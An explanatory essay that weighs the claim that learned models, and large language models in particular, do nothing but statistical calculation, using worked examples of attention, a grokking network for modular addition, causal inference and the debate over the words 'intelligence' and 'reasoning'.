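# Is machine learning only statistical calculation? Context, reasoning and what learned models represent

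## What is being claimed, and what does a learned model calculate?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program adjusts the numerical settings of a mathematical function until the function fits a set of data. The fitted function is called a learned model. Lenders use learned models to rank loan applicants, and biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on learned models called large language models, which assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text and use these probabilities to write. Most of these systems are called "artificial intelligence" (AI).

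Many critics object to that name because, in their view, the systems calculate statistical patterns and do not reason with regard to context, and words such as "intelligence" and "learning" hide this. Colin Ashruf, an independent adviser, sets out nearly all of this view in his essay *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (Technology and Society, 2026). He argues that what people call training is calibration, and that a program that "recognizes" a face compares pixels with a reference set and returns the most probable match. He says human-like intelligence would need contextual understanding based on experience of the world, and he would prefer a neutral name such as "adaptive statistical pattern engine". *Artificial Intelligence*, a university textbook from Clemson Open Textbooks, says more briefly that today's systems rely on large datasets and statistical methods and lack flexible,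 adaptive reasoning.

This view runs together five statements:

- The system works by numerical calculation, with settings fitted to data.
- It learns only surface statistics, that is, regularities in which words or other forms occur together, and nothing about what the forms describe.
- It does not reason.
- It cannot take account of context.
- "Intelligence" and "learning" are the wrong words for it.

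Everyone in the dispute accepts that learned models calculate. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) describes AI as applied statistics at scale, a description not meant to belittle it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue against ruling out machine cognition, but they also describe the path from input text to output text as a series of matrix multiplications.

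The other four statements are disputed, and different critics make different ones. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the paper that gave language models the nickname "stochastic parrots", focuses on surface statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that chatbots are fundamentally "only manipulating linguistic form". Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) focus on reasoning. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, they examine abduction, the inference from an observation to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They argue that language models use learned associations to produce text that looks like such inferences, because the models were trained on text written by people who were explaining things.

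Sociologists and anthropologists more often make the point about context. Dingwall (2023), in *How Intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that "computer says no" decisions anger the public because the algorithm misses local features that people notice. Lucy Suchman, interviewed for AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, contrasts the closed world of a dataset with the open world in which people act. She says robots have done well where engineers closed the world around them, as on an assembly line. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, call "AI" itself a marketing term that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies.

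A person can accept some of these statements and reject others. For example, someone may think that a chatbot reasons and still find "AI" a poor name for a category that also includes photo sorting. A hand-written program for checking logical proofs uses no statistics, but it takes no more account of circumstances than a credit score does. So insensitivity to context does not come from statistics alone, and showing that a system is statistical is not enough to show that it is insensitive to context.

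Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that authors in different disciplines use the word "reasoning" in different senses and so talk past one another. Context-sensitive reasoning can be defined as drawing conclusions that change in the right way when the relevant features of the situation change. Because this definition concerns what a system does, it doesn't require consciousness or a brain, and some critics will think it too weak for that reason.

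### From a weighted sum to a neural network

The simplest learned model is a weighted sum. Suppose a lender has records of several thousand past loans. For each borrower the records show the years in the current job, the number of missed payments on earlier debts, and whether the borrower repaid. With invented figures, a model for new applicants might be:

score = 0.5 + (0.1 × years in job) − (0.8 × missed payments)

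An applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. A fixed formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. For this applicant it gives 0.55, an estimated 55% chance of repayment.

The numbers 0.5, 0.1 and −0.8 are the model's parameters. A fitting program set them, not a person at the lender. The program starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's estimate for each past borrower with what that borrower did, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a past borrower with exactly this record defaulted, so the estimate of 55% was too high. One small correction by the usual method changes the parameters to about 0.49, 0.07 and −0.81, which lowers the estimate for the same record to 51%. The program repeats this over all the records many times, until further corrections bring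 little improvement. The quantity it minimizes, here the total error, is called the training objective. In other systems, training maximizes the objective, such as a reward.

*The New Associationism* (2026) defines learning in general as any computational process that uses input data to improve performance, and machine learning as the kind that finds and exploits statistical patterns. "Learning" in this technical sense means nothing more, and part of the dispute over vocabulary is whether such a modest process should share a word with what children do.

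A neural network consists of units, or "neurons", arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies an activation function, and passes the result to the next layer. A common activation function replaces every negative result with zero. Without activation functions, several layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

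That small change lets a network compute things that a single weighted sum cannot. For example, suppose a form has two boxes and is valid only if the applicant ticks exactly one. If a ticked box counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, no single weighted sum can pick out the valid forms, because if ticking either box alone raises the score, ticking both raises it further. Two units can do it. The first adds the boxes. The second adds them, subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to zero. The output is the first unit's result minus twice the second's. An empty form gives 0 − 0 = 0, one tick gives 1 − 0 = 1, and two ticks give 2 − 2 = 0. The calculation is still all addition and multiplication, but the effect of one box now depends on the other.

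Large networks have billions of parameters and, as Keller and Eisenmann note, can approximate any continuous function. Their size also makes it hard to find out what any one parameter is for. Engineers can write down the arithmetic in full, but they generally cannot tell from the fitted numbers what procedure it carries out, just as a stranger glancing at the two units above could not tell that they check a form. Ashruf sees no puzzle here because, he writes, the makers know exactly what the algorithm does and how. He is right about the arithmetic, but generally not about the procedure.

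### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words. One common scheme, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each part with an identifying number. For every token in its vocabulary the model then calculates

P(xₙ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₋₁)

which is the probability that token xₙ comes next, given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. Multiplying such terms yields the probability of a whole text, as Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, sets out. For "the cat sat" it is the probability of "the" as a first word, times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat".

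A program generates text by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. The picking may involve chance, but the model itself is a fixed function, so the same text and parameters give the same probabilities. A program can also remove the chance by always taking the most probable token. Floridi and colleagues call the process stochastic even then, because training starts from random settings and produces a model that encodes frequencies and correlations.

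Language models are older than neural networks, and the older ones worked by counting. An n-gram model records how often each word followed the previous two or three in some body of text. This method fails for longer sequences, because most of them have never occurred before. Schüle cites the standard calculation that, for sequences of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000, a model of this kind could need 10⁵⁰ separate parameters. A neural network computes the probabilities from its fitted parameters instead of storing a table of counts, so it can supply them for sequences that don't appear in its training data. No current system uses such a table, though people who call a chatbot "statistical" sometimes picture one.

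The difference bears on an argument in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025). Højer treats a language model as a finite-order Markov kernel, a fixed mapping from a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in the mapping, with no guarantee of logical consistency. Højer is right about the lack of a guarantee, but the description covers only the model's inputs and outputs. It fits a table of counts, a neural network, or a program that works through a proof before assigning its probabilities. Whether the calculation between input and output counts as reasoning must depend on what that calculation is.

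The objective in training is to make the actual next token as probable as possible. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The fitting program then slightly adjusts the parameters, as the lender's did, except that there are billions of them and the records are trillions of words of text.

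### One step of attention

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017. A transformer gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Apart from information about position, the vector starts out the same wherever the token occurs, and the model then revises it layer by layer using the surrounding text. It does this mainly through attention, which mixes in information from other tokens, weighted by learned relevance.

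Millière and Buckner illustrate attention with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where "it" refers to the class. To revise the vector for "it", the model multiplies that vector by fitted parameters to make a "query". It makes a "key" and a "value" from each earlier token in the same way. It then multiplies the query and each key number by number, adds up the products and rescales the sum by a fixed factor, which gives one score per earlier token. Leaving out the small words, suppose "class" scores 2, "student" 1 and "chose" 0. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, here 11.11.

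| Earlier word | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| class | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| student | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| chose | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The weights always add up to 1, and the model uses them to mix the values. If the value for "class" is (1, 0), for "student" (0, 1) and for "chose" (0, 0), the mixture is (0.67, 0.24). The model adds this mixture to the vector for "it", which now carries more information from "class" than from "student". Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single position in them rarely has such a clear meaning.

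Training fixes the parameters, but the model calculates the weights anew for each text. If the sentence contained "because she was bored" instead, the same parameters applied to "she" might give "student" a score of 2 and "class" a score of 1, and the mixture would then give more weight to "student" than to "class". In a model that writes from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The word "easy" therefore cannot affect the vector for "it", so the model can only combine information from the two words at "easy" or a later token.

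A transformer runs many such operations in parallel in every layer, and each can track a different relation, such as which verb goes with which subject. Ordinary layers of weighted sums and activation functions come in between. At the end, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into next-token probabilities.

A transformer gives the same word different vectors depending on the surrounding words, or co-text. In Schüle's example, it represents "play" one way in "the children play" and another way in "theatrical play". Transformers are designed to be sensitive to co-text, and nobody disputes that they are. Dingwall and Suchman, however, use "context" to mean the situation in which people use the words, and a model receives only as much of that situation as somebody has put into its input.

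### Training after the first training

Predicting text is only the first stage in making a chatbot. In this stage, called pretraining, developers fit the model's parameters to a huge collection of websites, books, articles and computer code. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. If given a question, it may well produce several more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

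Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They also collect human judgments of which of several responses is better, and adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more probable. What the industry calls reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, go through another step. Developers give the model problems in mathematics or programming whose answers a computer can check, and reward it when the final answer is right. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described this method for its R1 model in 2025.

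These later stages change the training objective. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text that people wrote. Training on checkable problems gives full reward for a right answer, even if no person ever wrote the working that led to it. Current chatbots are therefore trained to do more than imitate human text, although they still produce their answers one token at a time from a probability distribution.

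How deep the change goes is less certain. Schüle argued in 2024 that training on human preferences mostly steers the output and leaves a model's internal representation of language largely unchanged, though he acknowledged that others disagree. He wrote before training on checkable answers became widespread, so his judgment may not apply to reasoning models. Floridi and colleagues confine their argument to text-only models that work by token completion. This includes most reasoning models when they answer in text, but Floridi and colleagues use human writing to explain why the output resembles reasoning and say little about rewards for correctness.

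### One name for many systems

Machine learning covers far more than chatbots. Bender lists systems that predict protein shapes, transcribe speech, match photographs of the same person and recommend products. She objects that a single label makes these separate, purpose-built tools look like one flexible mind. The objection has merit, but it applies less to large language models, since one model can translate, summarize and write computer code without being rebuilt for each task.

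The variety of models also counts against sweeping denials. Ashruf's description of face matching may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the same is true of a model that writes proofs. The claim about surface statistics hardly makes sense in its usual form for a protein model, because the training data includes the protein shapes themselves, as measured in laboratories. Few people would claim that such a model reasons about proteins, but that doesn't make its predictions less useful.

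The lender's weighted sum is the case that best supports the critics' view. It has two inputs, and neither records a hospital stay. If an applicant missed a payment while in the hospital, the model subtracts 0.8 as it would for anyone else who missed one, and better fitting could not change that. A large language model can take in the applicant's letter explaining what happened, but only tests of such models can show whether they give the explanation its proper weight.

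## Does statistical training mean that a model does nothing but statistics?

Some critics argue that we can know a language model's limits from how it was trained, without testing it. They reason that a model fitted to text can contain only the statistics of text. Critics have based this conclusion on the fact that the training data contains only text, on the mathematical form of the trained model, and on the difference between correlation and cause.

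### The octopus on the cable

The best-known version comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for "natural language understanding"). By "form" they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By "meaning" they mean the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

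1. Meaning connects forms to something outside language.
2. A language model, which they define as a system trained only to predict strings of text, receives nothing but form.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out the connection.
4. Such a system therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually predicts B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

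The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a catapult made from coconuts, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends back a compliment that B often used. A accepts the reply because she reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus fails here because a useful answer requires connecting words to things.

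Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without giving it any inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. This test is unfair, as they acknowledge, because the training data lack the information that the task needs. They also consider the objection that shared code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should produce for a given input. They accept that a learner could get partial access to meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize them.

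This concession weakens the argument considerably, because ordinary text is full of similar material, such as sums with their answers and questions with their replies. It is also unclear whether a learner needs special equipment. A model predicts the text of a test file more accurately if it works out what the code does, even if nobody has marked which lines are tests.

The octopus story also combines a claim about reference with a prediction about behavior. Even if the octopus could never pick out a coconut from a row of objects, its messages need not go wrong. Bender and Koller tried the prediction on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One of its suggestions for dealing with the bear was to take a stick and punch the animal. Given "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten and five in different attempts, but never eight. Bender and Koller judged this sum to be beyond any pure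 language model, because it requires interpreting words in a world outside language, in this case arithmetic.

That judgment turned out to be wrong. Larger models trained only to predict text add small numbers reliably. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. This is weaker evidence, because they have had further training, and Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data include more than form. Text seems to contain enough information for learning arithmetic, at least. The claim about reference to physical things may still be true.

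Even if the whole octopus argument succeeded, it would not show that a language model does nothing but statistics. In the 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender still describes the octopus as an intelligent learner with access only to form. Because the argument assumes that the learner is intelligent, it cannot prove that the learner lacks intelligence. It would establish a limit on what the octopus can know about, but not how the octopus works out its replies.

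### What the stochastic parrots paper asserted

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave language models their nickname. Most of the paper is about how big is too big for a language model. It discusses energy use, the cost of research, and collections of web text too large for anyone to document. For example, it cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. It recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can document.

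The paper also says that no language understanding takes place in these systems, and gives two reasons: the argument from form, and experiments in which the scores of BERT, a Google model from 2018, fell sharply after researchers altered certain test questions to remove accidental clues. In one case, which Bender and Koller describe, BERT's score fell to chance after the researchers added negated versions of the original items. This is good evidence that BERT used a shortcut on that test, meaning a rule that gives right answers without using the ability the test was meant to measure. It is weak evidence about other models and tests.

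Bender and colleagues famously describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". Just before this, they say that the text a model generates is not based on any model of the world, and cannot be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This reason does not support so broad a conclusion. The lack of a listener in training might prevent a system from forming a model of the reader's mind, but it is hard to see why it would prevent the system from forming a model of, say, a chessboard.

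Later writers have used the phrase to make broader claims. Floridi and colleagues say critics chose it to stress that the models mimic language without understanding or reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite the paper among accounts that attribute the models' abilities to memorization and shallow pattern matching. But the 2021 argument is about meaning, not reasoning. The paper also distinguishes transformers from older n-gram models, although it stresses that developers train both to predict strings.

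The misunderstanding comes partly from the wording, since "stitching together" sequences that a system has "observed" sounds like copying and pasting. Bender's summary in the 2026 lecture lists environmental and financial costs, biased data, the reproduction of oppression, and the risk that synthetic text misleads people. None of these depends on how a model calculates its next word. People may well read too much into fluent text even when a capable system produced it.

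### A fixed map from text to probabilities

Højer gives the argument a mathematical form. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, asks what "reasoning" could mean for such a fixed map, and proposes two measures. The first is how much the probabilities change when someone rewrites the text without changing its logic, and the second is how far the probability of a valid conclusion falls below 1.

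For example, suppose a model reads "All cats are mammals. Tom is a cat. So Tom is a" and gives "mammal" a probability of 0.97, which is 0.03 short of certainty. If swapping the first two sentences lowers that probability to 0.90, the change in order has shifted the model's probabilities by at least 0.07. A perfectly logical system would have a shortfall of zero and a shift of zero.

These measures are useful and come close to testing context-sensitive reasoning, since they check whether conclusions stay the same when only irrelevant features change. Højer goes further and attributes whatever consistency a model shows to regularities in the data, not to logical inference, because training does not enforce either kind of consistency. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference" in its statistical sense.

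But a program that works through proofs can also be a Markov kernel. It would score zero on both measures, and nobody would say that its answers only reflect regularities in data. Højer himself notes that a language model's parameters define the kernel only implicitly, which obscures the kernel's structure.

Some arithmetic shows how much the description leaves open. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads contexts of 1,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. Written out as a table, with one row for each possible context, the kernel would have

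50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

rows. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 contexts, so it leaves practically all the rows empty. The model gives probabilities for every row all the same, and the word "kernel" does not specify how it computes them.

This also limits an example that Floridi and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. They say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation in its training data. That may be a fair description for a sentence that thousands of people have written, but a thousand-token question that nobody has asked before has no most common continuation in that data.

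Language models memorize some passages word for word, but they can memorize only a limited amount, and they produce text that is not in their training data. Careful critics do not claim that models look answers up. Millière and Buckner compare that idea to "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges.

A better hypothesis, which Millière and Buckner attribute to more sophisticated skeptics, is that models interpolate, meaning they answer well when a new case is close enough to training examples and fail when it is not. Tests can support or refute this hypothesis, but much depends on what "close" means. If a system treats 100 + 50 as close to 99 + 51 because the sums are equal, then interpolating between examples amounts to adding.

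### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call the step that these arguments share the redescription fallacy. Developers pretrain a model to reduce its error in predicting tokens, and the fallacy is to infer from this that the model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. They argue that anyone who reasons this way overlooks the later stages of training, which optimize the model for other things, and mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the model does.

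The second mistake matters more, because it would still be a mistake even for a model with no later training. An objective determines how training scores an answer but doesn't prescribe how the model reaches it, and several methods may earn the same score. If an examiner marks only final answers, a student can memorize old papers or learn the subject, and we can't tell which from the marking scheme alone.

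In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model might rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. For decades many linguists took such arguments to show that no one could learn grammar from data alone. Yet the predictions of modern language models follow grammatical structure. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Many such tests show that models generally get this right.

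Millière and Buckner also report an experiment with language models whose training text always placed the verb right next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences that separated the two by many words. Statistical training had produced a rule that also applied to arrangements absent from the training data. This does not show that children learn grammar in the same way, since language models are trained on far more words than any child hears.

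Facts about design and training can still settle some questions. Researchers can use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to prove that a certain kind of transformer cannot solve certain problems without extra steps or design changes. Training data also limit what a model can plausibly learn. But it would also be a fallacy to infer that a model reasons because reasoning would help it predict text, since training may produce a method that requires less computation and works nearly as well.

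### A network that learned to add

One small network shows in full detail how a learned method can differ from what the training objective might suggest. The network was trained to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. When a sum reaches 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and its output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was represented by an arbitrary token, so nothing about the token for 50 showed that it comes after 49. The researchers used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs for training, about 3,830, and kept the remaining 8,939 or so for testing.

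The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". A table of counts could not have done this, because its rows for the unseen pairs would be empty.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the procedure from the parameters. The network turns each number into a rotation. At one of its settings, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring complete turns, 100 becomes about 140 degrees and 50 about 70. These add up to about 210 degrees, which is also the angle for 37. Adding the angles subtracts 113 automatically, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

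The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles by means of identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For each possible answer, the output layer then computes the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and that answer's angle. The cosine is 1 when the two angles match and smaller otherwise.

One setting isn't enough to give a clear result. With steps of 14/113 of a turn, the wrong answer 45 lies only about 3 degrees from the right answer 37. The network therefore uses five settings at once and adds up the results. For 100 + 50, with equal weight for each setting, they are:

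| Size of one step, in 113ths of a turn | Cosine for 37 | Cosine for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Every wrong answer totals less than 5, so the right one always wins. The real network gives the five settings somewhat different weights.

To check that they had not read this procedure into the numbers, the researchers changed the network. Removing any one of the five settings from the output made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. When they blocked the part of the internal activity that carries the five settings, the network did worse than a uniform guess.

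The network's training history matters even more for the argument about objectives. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its examples, as a critic would expect. The rotation procedure formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The memorized answers faded only after that, and then accuracy on new pairs jumped. The training data and the objective were the same throughout, and the network scored perfectly on its training pairs both when it relied on a memorized list and when it relied on a general procedure. An observer therefore could not have determined from the data or the objective which one it was using.

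Training steadily pulled all parameters toward zero, and without this or a similar constraint, the network only memorized its training examples. This supports a modest version of the critics' view, because ordinary fitting does not guarantee that a network will learn a general procedure.

Researchers have since found other procedures in similar networks. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one is called "pizza" (the rotation procedure is the "clock"), and a network can use several at once. The procedure for multiplication modulo 113 looked much messier at first, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from the method of analysis. The network turns multiplication into addition with discrete logarithms, which replace each number with an exponent.

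The trick is easy to see on a smaller clock with 7 hours, where 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Direct calculation gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. The example is also a reason for caution about large models, because failing to find an orderly procedure inside a network does not show that there is none.

The addition network is a counterexample to the claim that any system fitted to examples of symbols can learn only which symbols occur together. If the rotation procedure itself counts as a statistical regularity, then "statistics" includes arithmetic, and calling a model statistical no longer implies any limit on what it can do.

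However, the example proves nothing about chatbots. The network had a single task with an exact rule and was trained on nearly a third of all possible cases, while a language model is trained on almost none of the cases possible in its task. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more mechanisms for harder tasks, and that even this analysis took a lot of manual work. Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of a board game, is a somewhat more complex example, but its task is also very different from handling ordinary language.

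### Curve fitting and causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his mathematics of causation, raises a different objection, that a system can fit its data perfectly and still give wrong answers about what would happen if somebody acted. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) quotes his remark that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting".

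Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them with a severe form of an illness. Doctors gave a drug mainly to the severe cases. These invented figures show how many recovered:

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

A model fitted only to the totals predicts that a patient on the drug is less likely to recover. This prediction is correct for patients like those in the records, but it is harmful as advice, because the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. If severity alone influenced the doctors' choice, giving everyone the drug would lead to 70% recovering, and giving it to nobody would lead to 60%. In Pearl's notation, the probability of recovery given that a patient takes the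 drug is 0.58, while the probability given do(drug), meaning that someone intervenes to give it, is 0.70.

Whether the calculation should include severity depends on how the data came about, which the numbers alone don't show. Suppose doctors had chosen patients at random, and "severe" described their condition a week after treatment. Then the same table would suggest that the drug makes the illness worse, and the totals of 58% and 72% would be the right guide. The correct advice would be reversed even though the data are the same.

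This is mathematically beyond dispute for any system that learns only from observation. It is less clear whether it applies to language models. Their training text includes clinical trial reports, repair manuals, and accounts of what happened after somebody pulled a lever. People carried out these interventions and recorded the results, often explaining the cause. A model can learn from such text that a drug works, or that doctors should check how a study chose its patients. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests, the model also learns from the consequences of its own output, so it no longer learns only from observation.

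This reply also has limits, because a model may repeat the published conclusion about one drug and still be unable to apply the method to another. Tests with unfamiliar cases are needed to find out whether it can. But its training data do not rule this out, whereas data containing only the totals in the hospital's table would.

Bishop thinks that causal reasoning would not help machines understand, because no kind of computation can produce understanding. His objection applies to all computer programs, not only statistical ones. If he is right, a hand-written program that implemented Pearl's mathematics perfectly would also lack understanding.

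### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, derives what a system must contain from what it can do, regardless of how it was trained. It proves that if an agent reaches enough different goals that take several steps, its choices of action determine an approximate model of its environment, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.

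The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button turns on a light with some unknown probability. The agent will press it 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the light comes on at most r times or that it comes on more than r times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to reach. If it picks "more than r" for every r up to 69 and "at most r" from 70 upward, the probability must be close to 0.7. An observer can infer this from the choices without looking inside the agent.

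If P is the true probability of some transition, n is the greatest number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and at most 0.02 for goals with 1,001 steps. With only two steps, the bound is 0.75, which is useless. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model.

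The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the current state completely. Real conversations and workplaces do not meet these conditions. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents performed well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

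The theorem applies to statistically trained systems too, so if a system fitted to data reaches a wide range of goals over many steps, its behavior encodes a predictive model. Researchers have to measure whether a given language model is that capable. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem does not show that an agent uses the encoded model to plan.

It only partly answers Pearl. The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts, so they are about interventions, not mere correlations. An agent that knew them for the hospital would know that 70% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug. But the probabilities do not determine how things that change at the same moment affect each other. The agent could know exactly what the drug does and still not know whether the patients' fever causes their fatigue or the reverse.

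## What do scholars of technology object to in the words "intelligence", "learning" and "reasoning"?

Many scholars who study technology as a social practice object to the words people use to describe models, whereas the arguments from training concern what a model cannot do. These scholars argue that using words such as "intelligence", "learning" and "reasoning" assumes the answer to a question that should be open, and that this benefits the companies selling the products. One of their main arguments comes from an AI researcher who criticized his own colleagues fifty years ago.

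### Wishful mnemonics

A program runs the same way whatever its parts are named. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the mental abilities they hoped to produce, such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and he called these names wishful mnemonics. In a passage that Bender and Inie (2026) quote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

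In a summary with the same title as the paper, Jocelyn Ireson-Paine reports that McDermott admitted to the faults he ridiculed and spent three pages on the harmless-looking name "is a". Suppose a program stores a link called IS-A between the symbols FIDO and DOG. The name suggests that the program knows what kind of thing Fido is, but the program may do nothing with the link except print it. If it instead uses the link to apply stored facts about dogs to Fido, and so answers "four" when asked how many legs he has, it implements a small part of what people mean by "is a". Renaming the link G0035 would not change what the program does in either case.

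McDermott was writing about programs whose rules people had typed in by hand, so his complaint has nothing to do with statistics. His test also applies to names that understate what a system does. A bad name is a reason to look more closely at a system, but it is not evidence about what the system can do. If Nanda and colleagues had called their small network CORRELATE, it would still have added numbers modulo 113. They did what McDermott asked by working out from the parameters what the network implements and then disabling parts of it to check.

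The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, as with the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When a program scores higher on it than people do, a journalist can report that a machine has "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding", as a headline Mitchell cites did. Only the test's name supports that conclusion. If the program used a shortcut, as BERT did on the items that researchers later negated, the headline is false even though the score is real.

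### How "AI" came to look like one thing

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, written with three colleagues, for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender says it was a marketing term from the start. The project was to cover programming languages, artificial neurons, the difficulty of computations and machines that improve themselves, and McCarthy needed one name for all of it that would appeal to a funder. He also wanted to distance the work from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control associated with Norbert Wiener. The proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture let McCarthy and his colleagues build on it without defending it or defining its terms.

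In the spring of 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", as Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) recounts. The post quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks their name would have left far fewer myths to deal with. He may be right, but Newell and Simon still needed mental words to explain the kinds of behavior their term covered, which they listed as learning, problem solving and pattern recognition.

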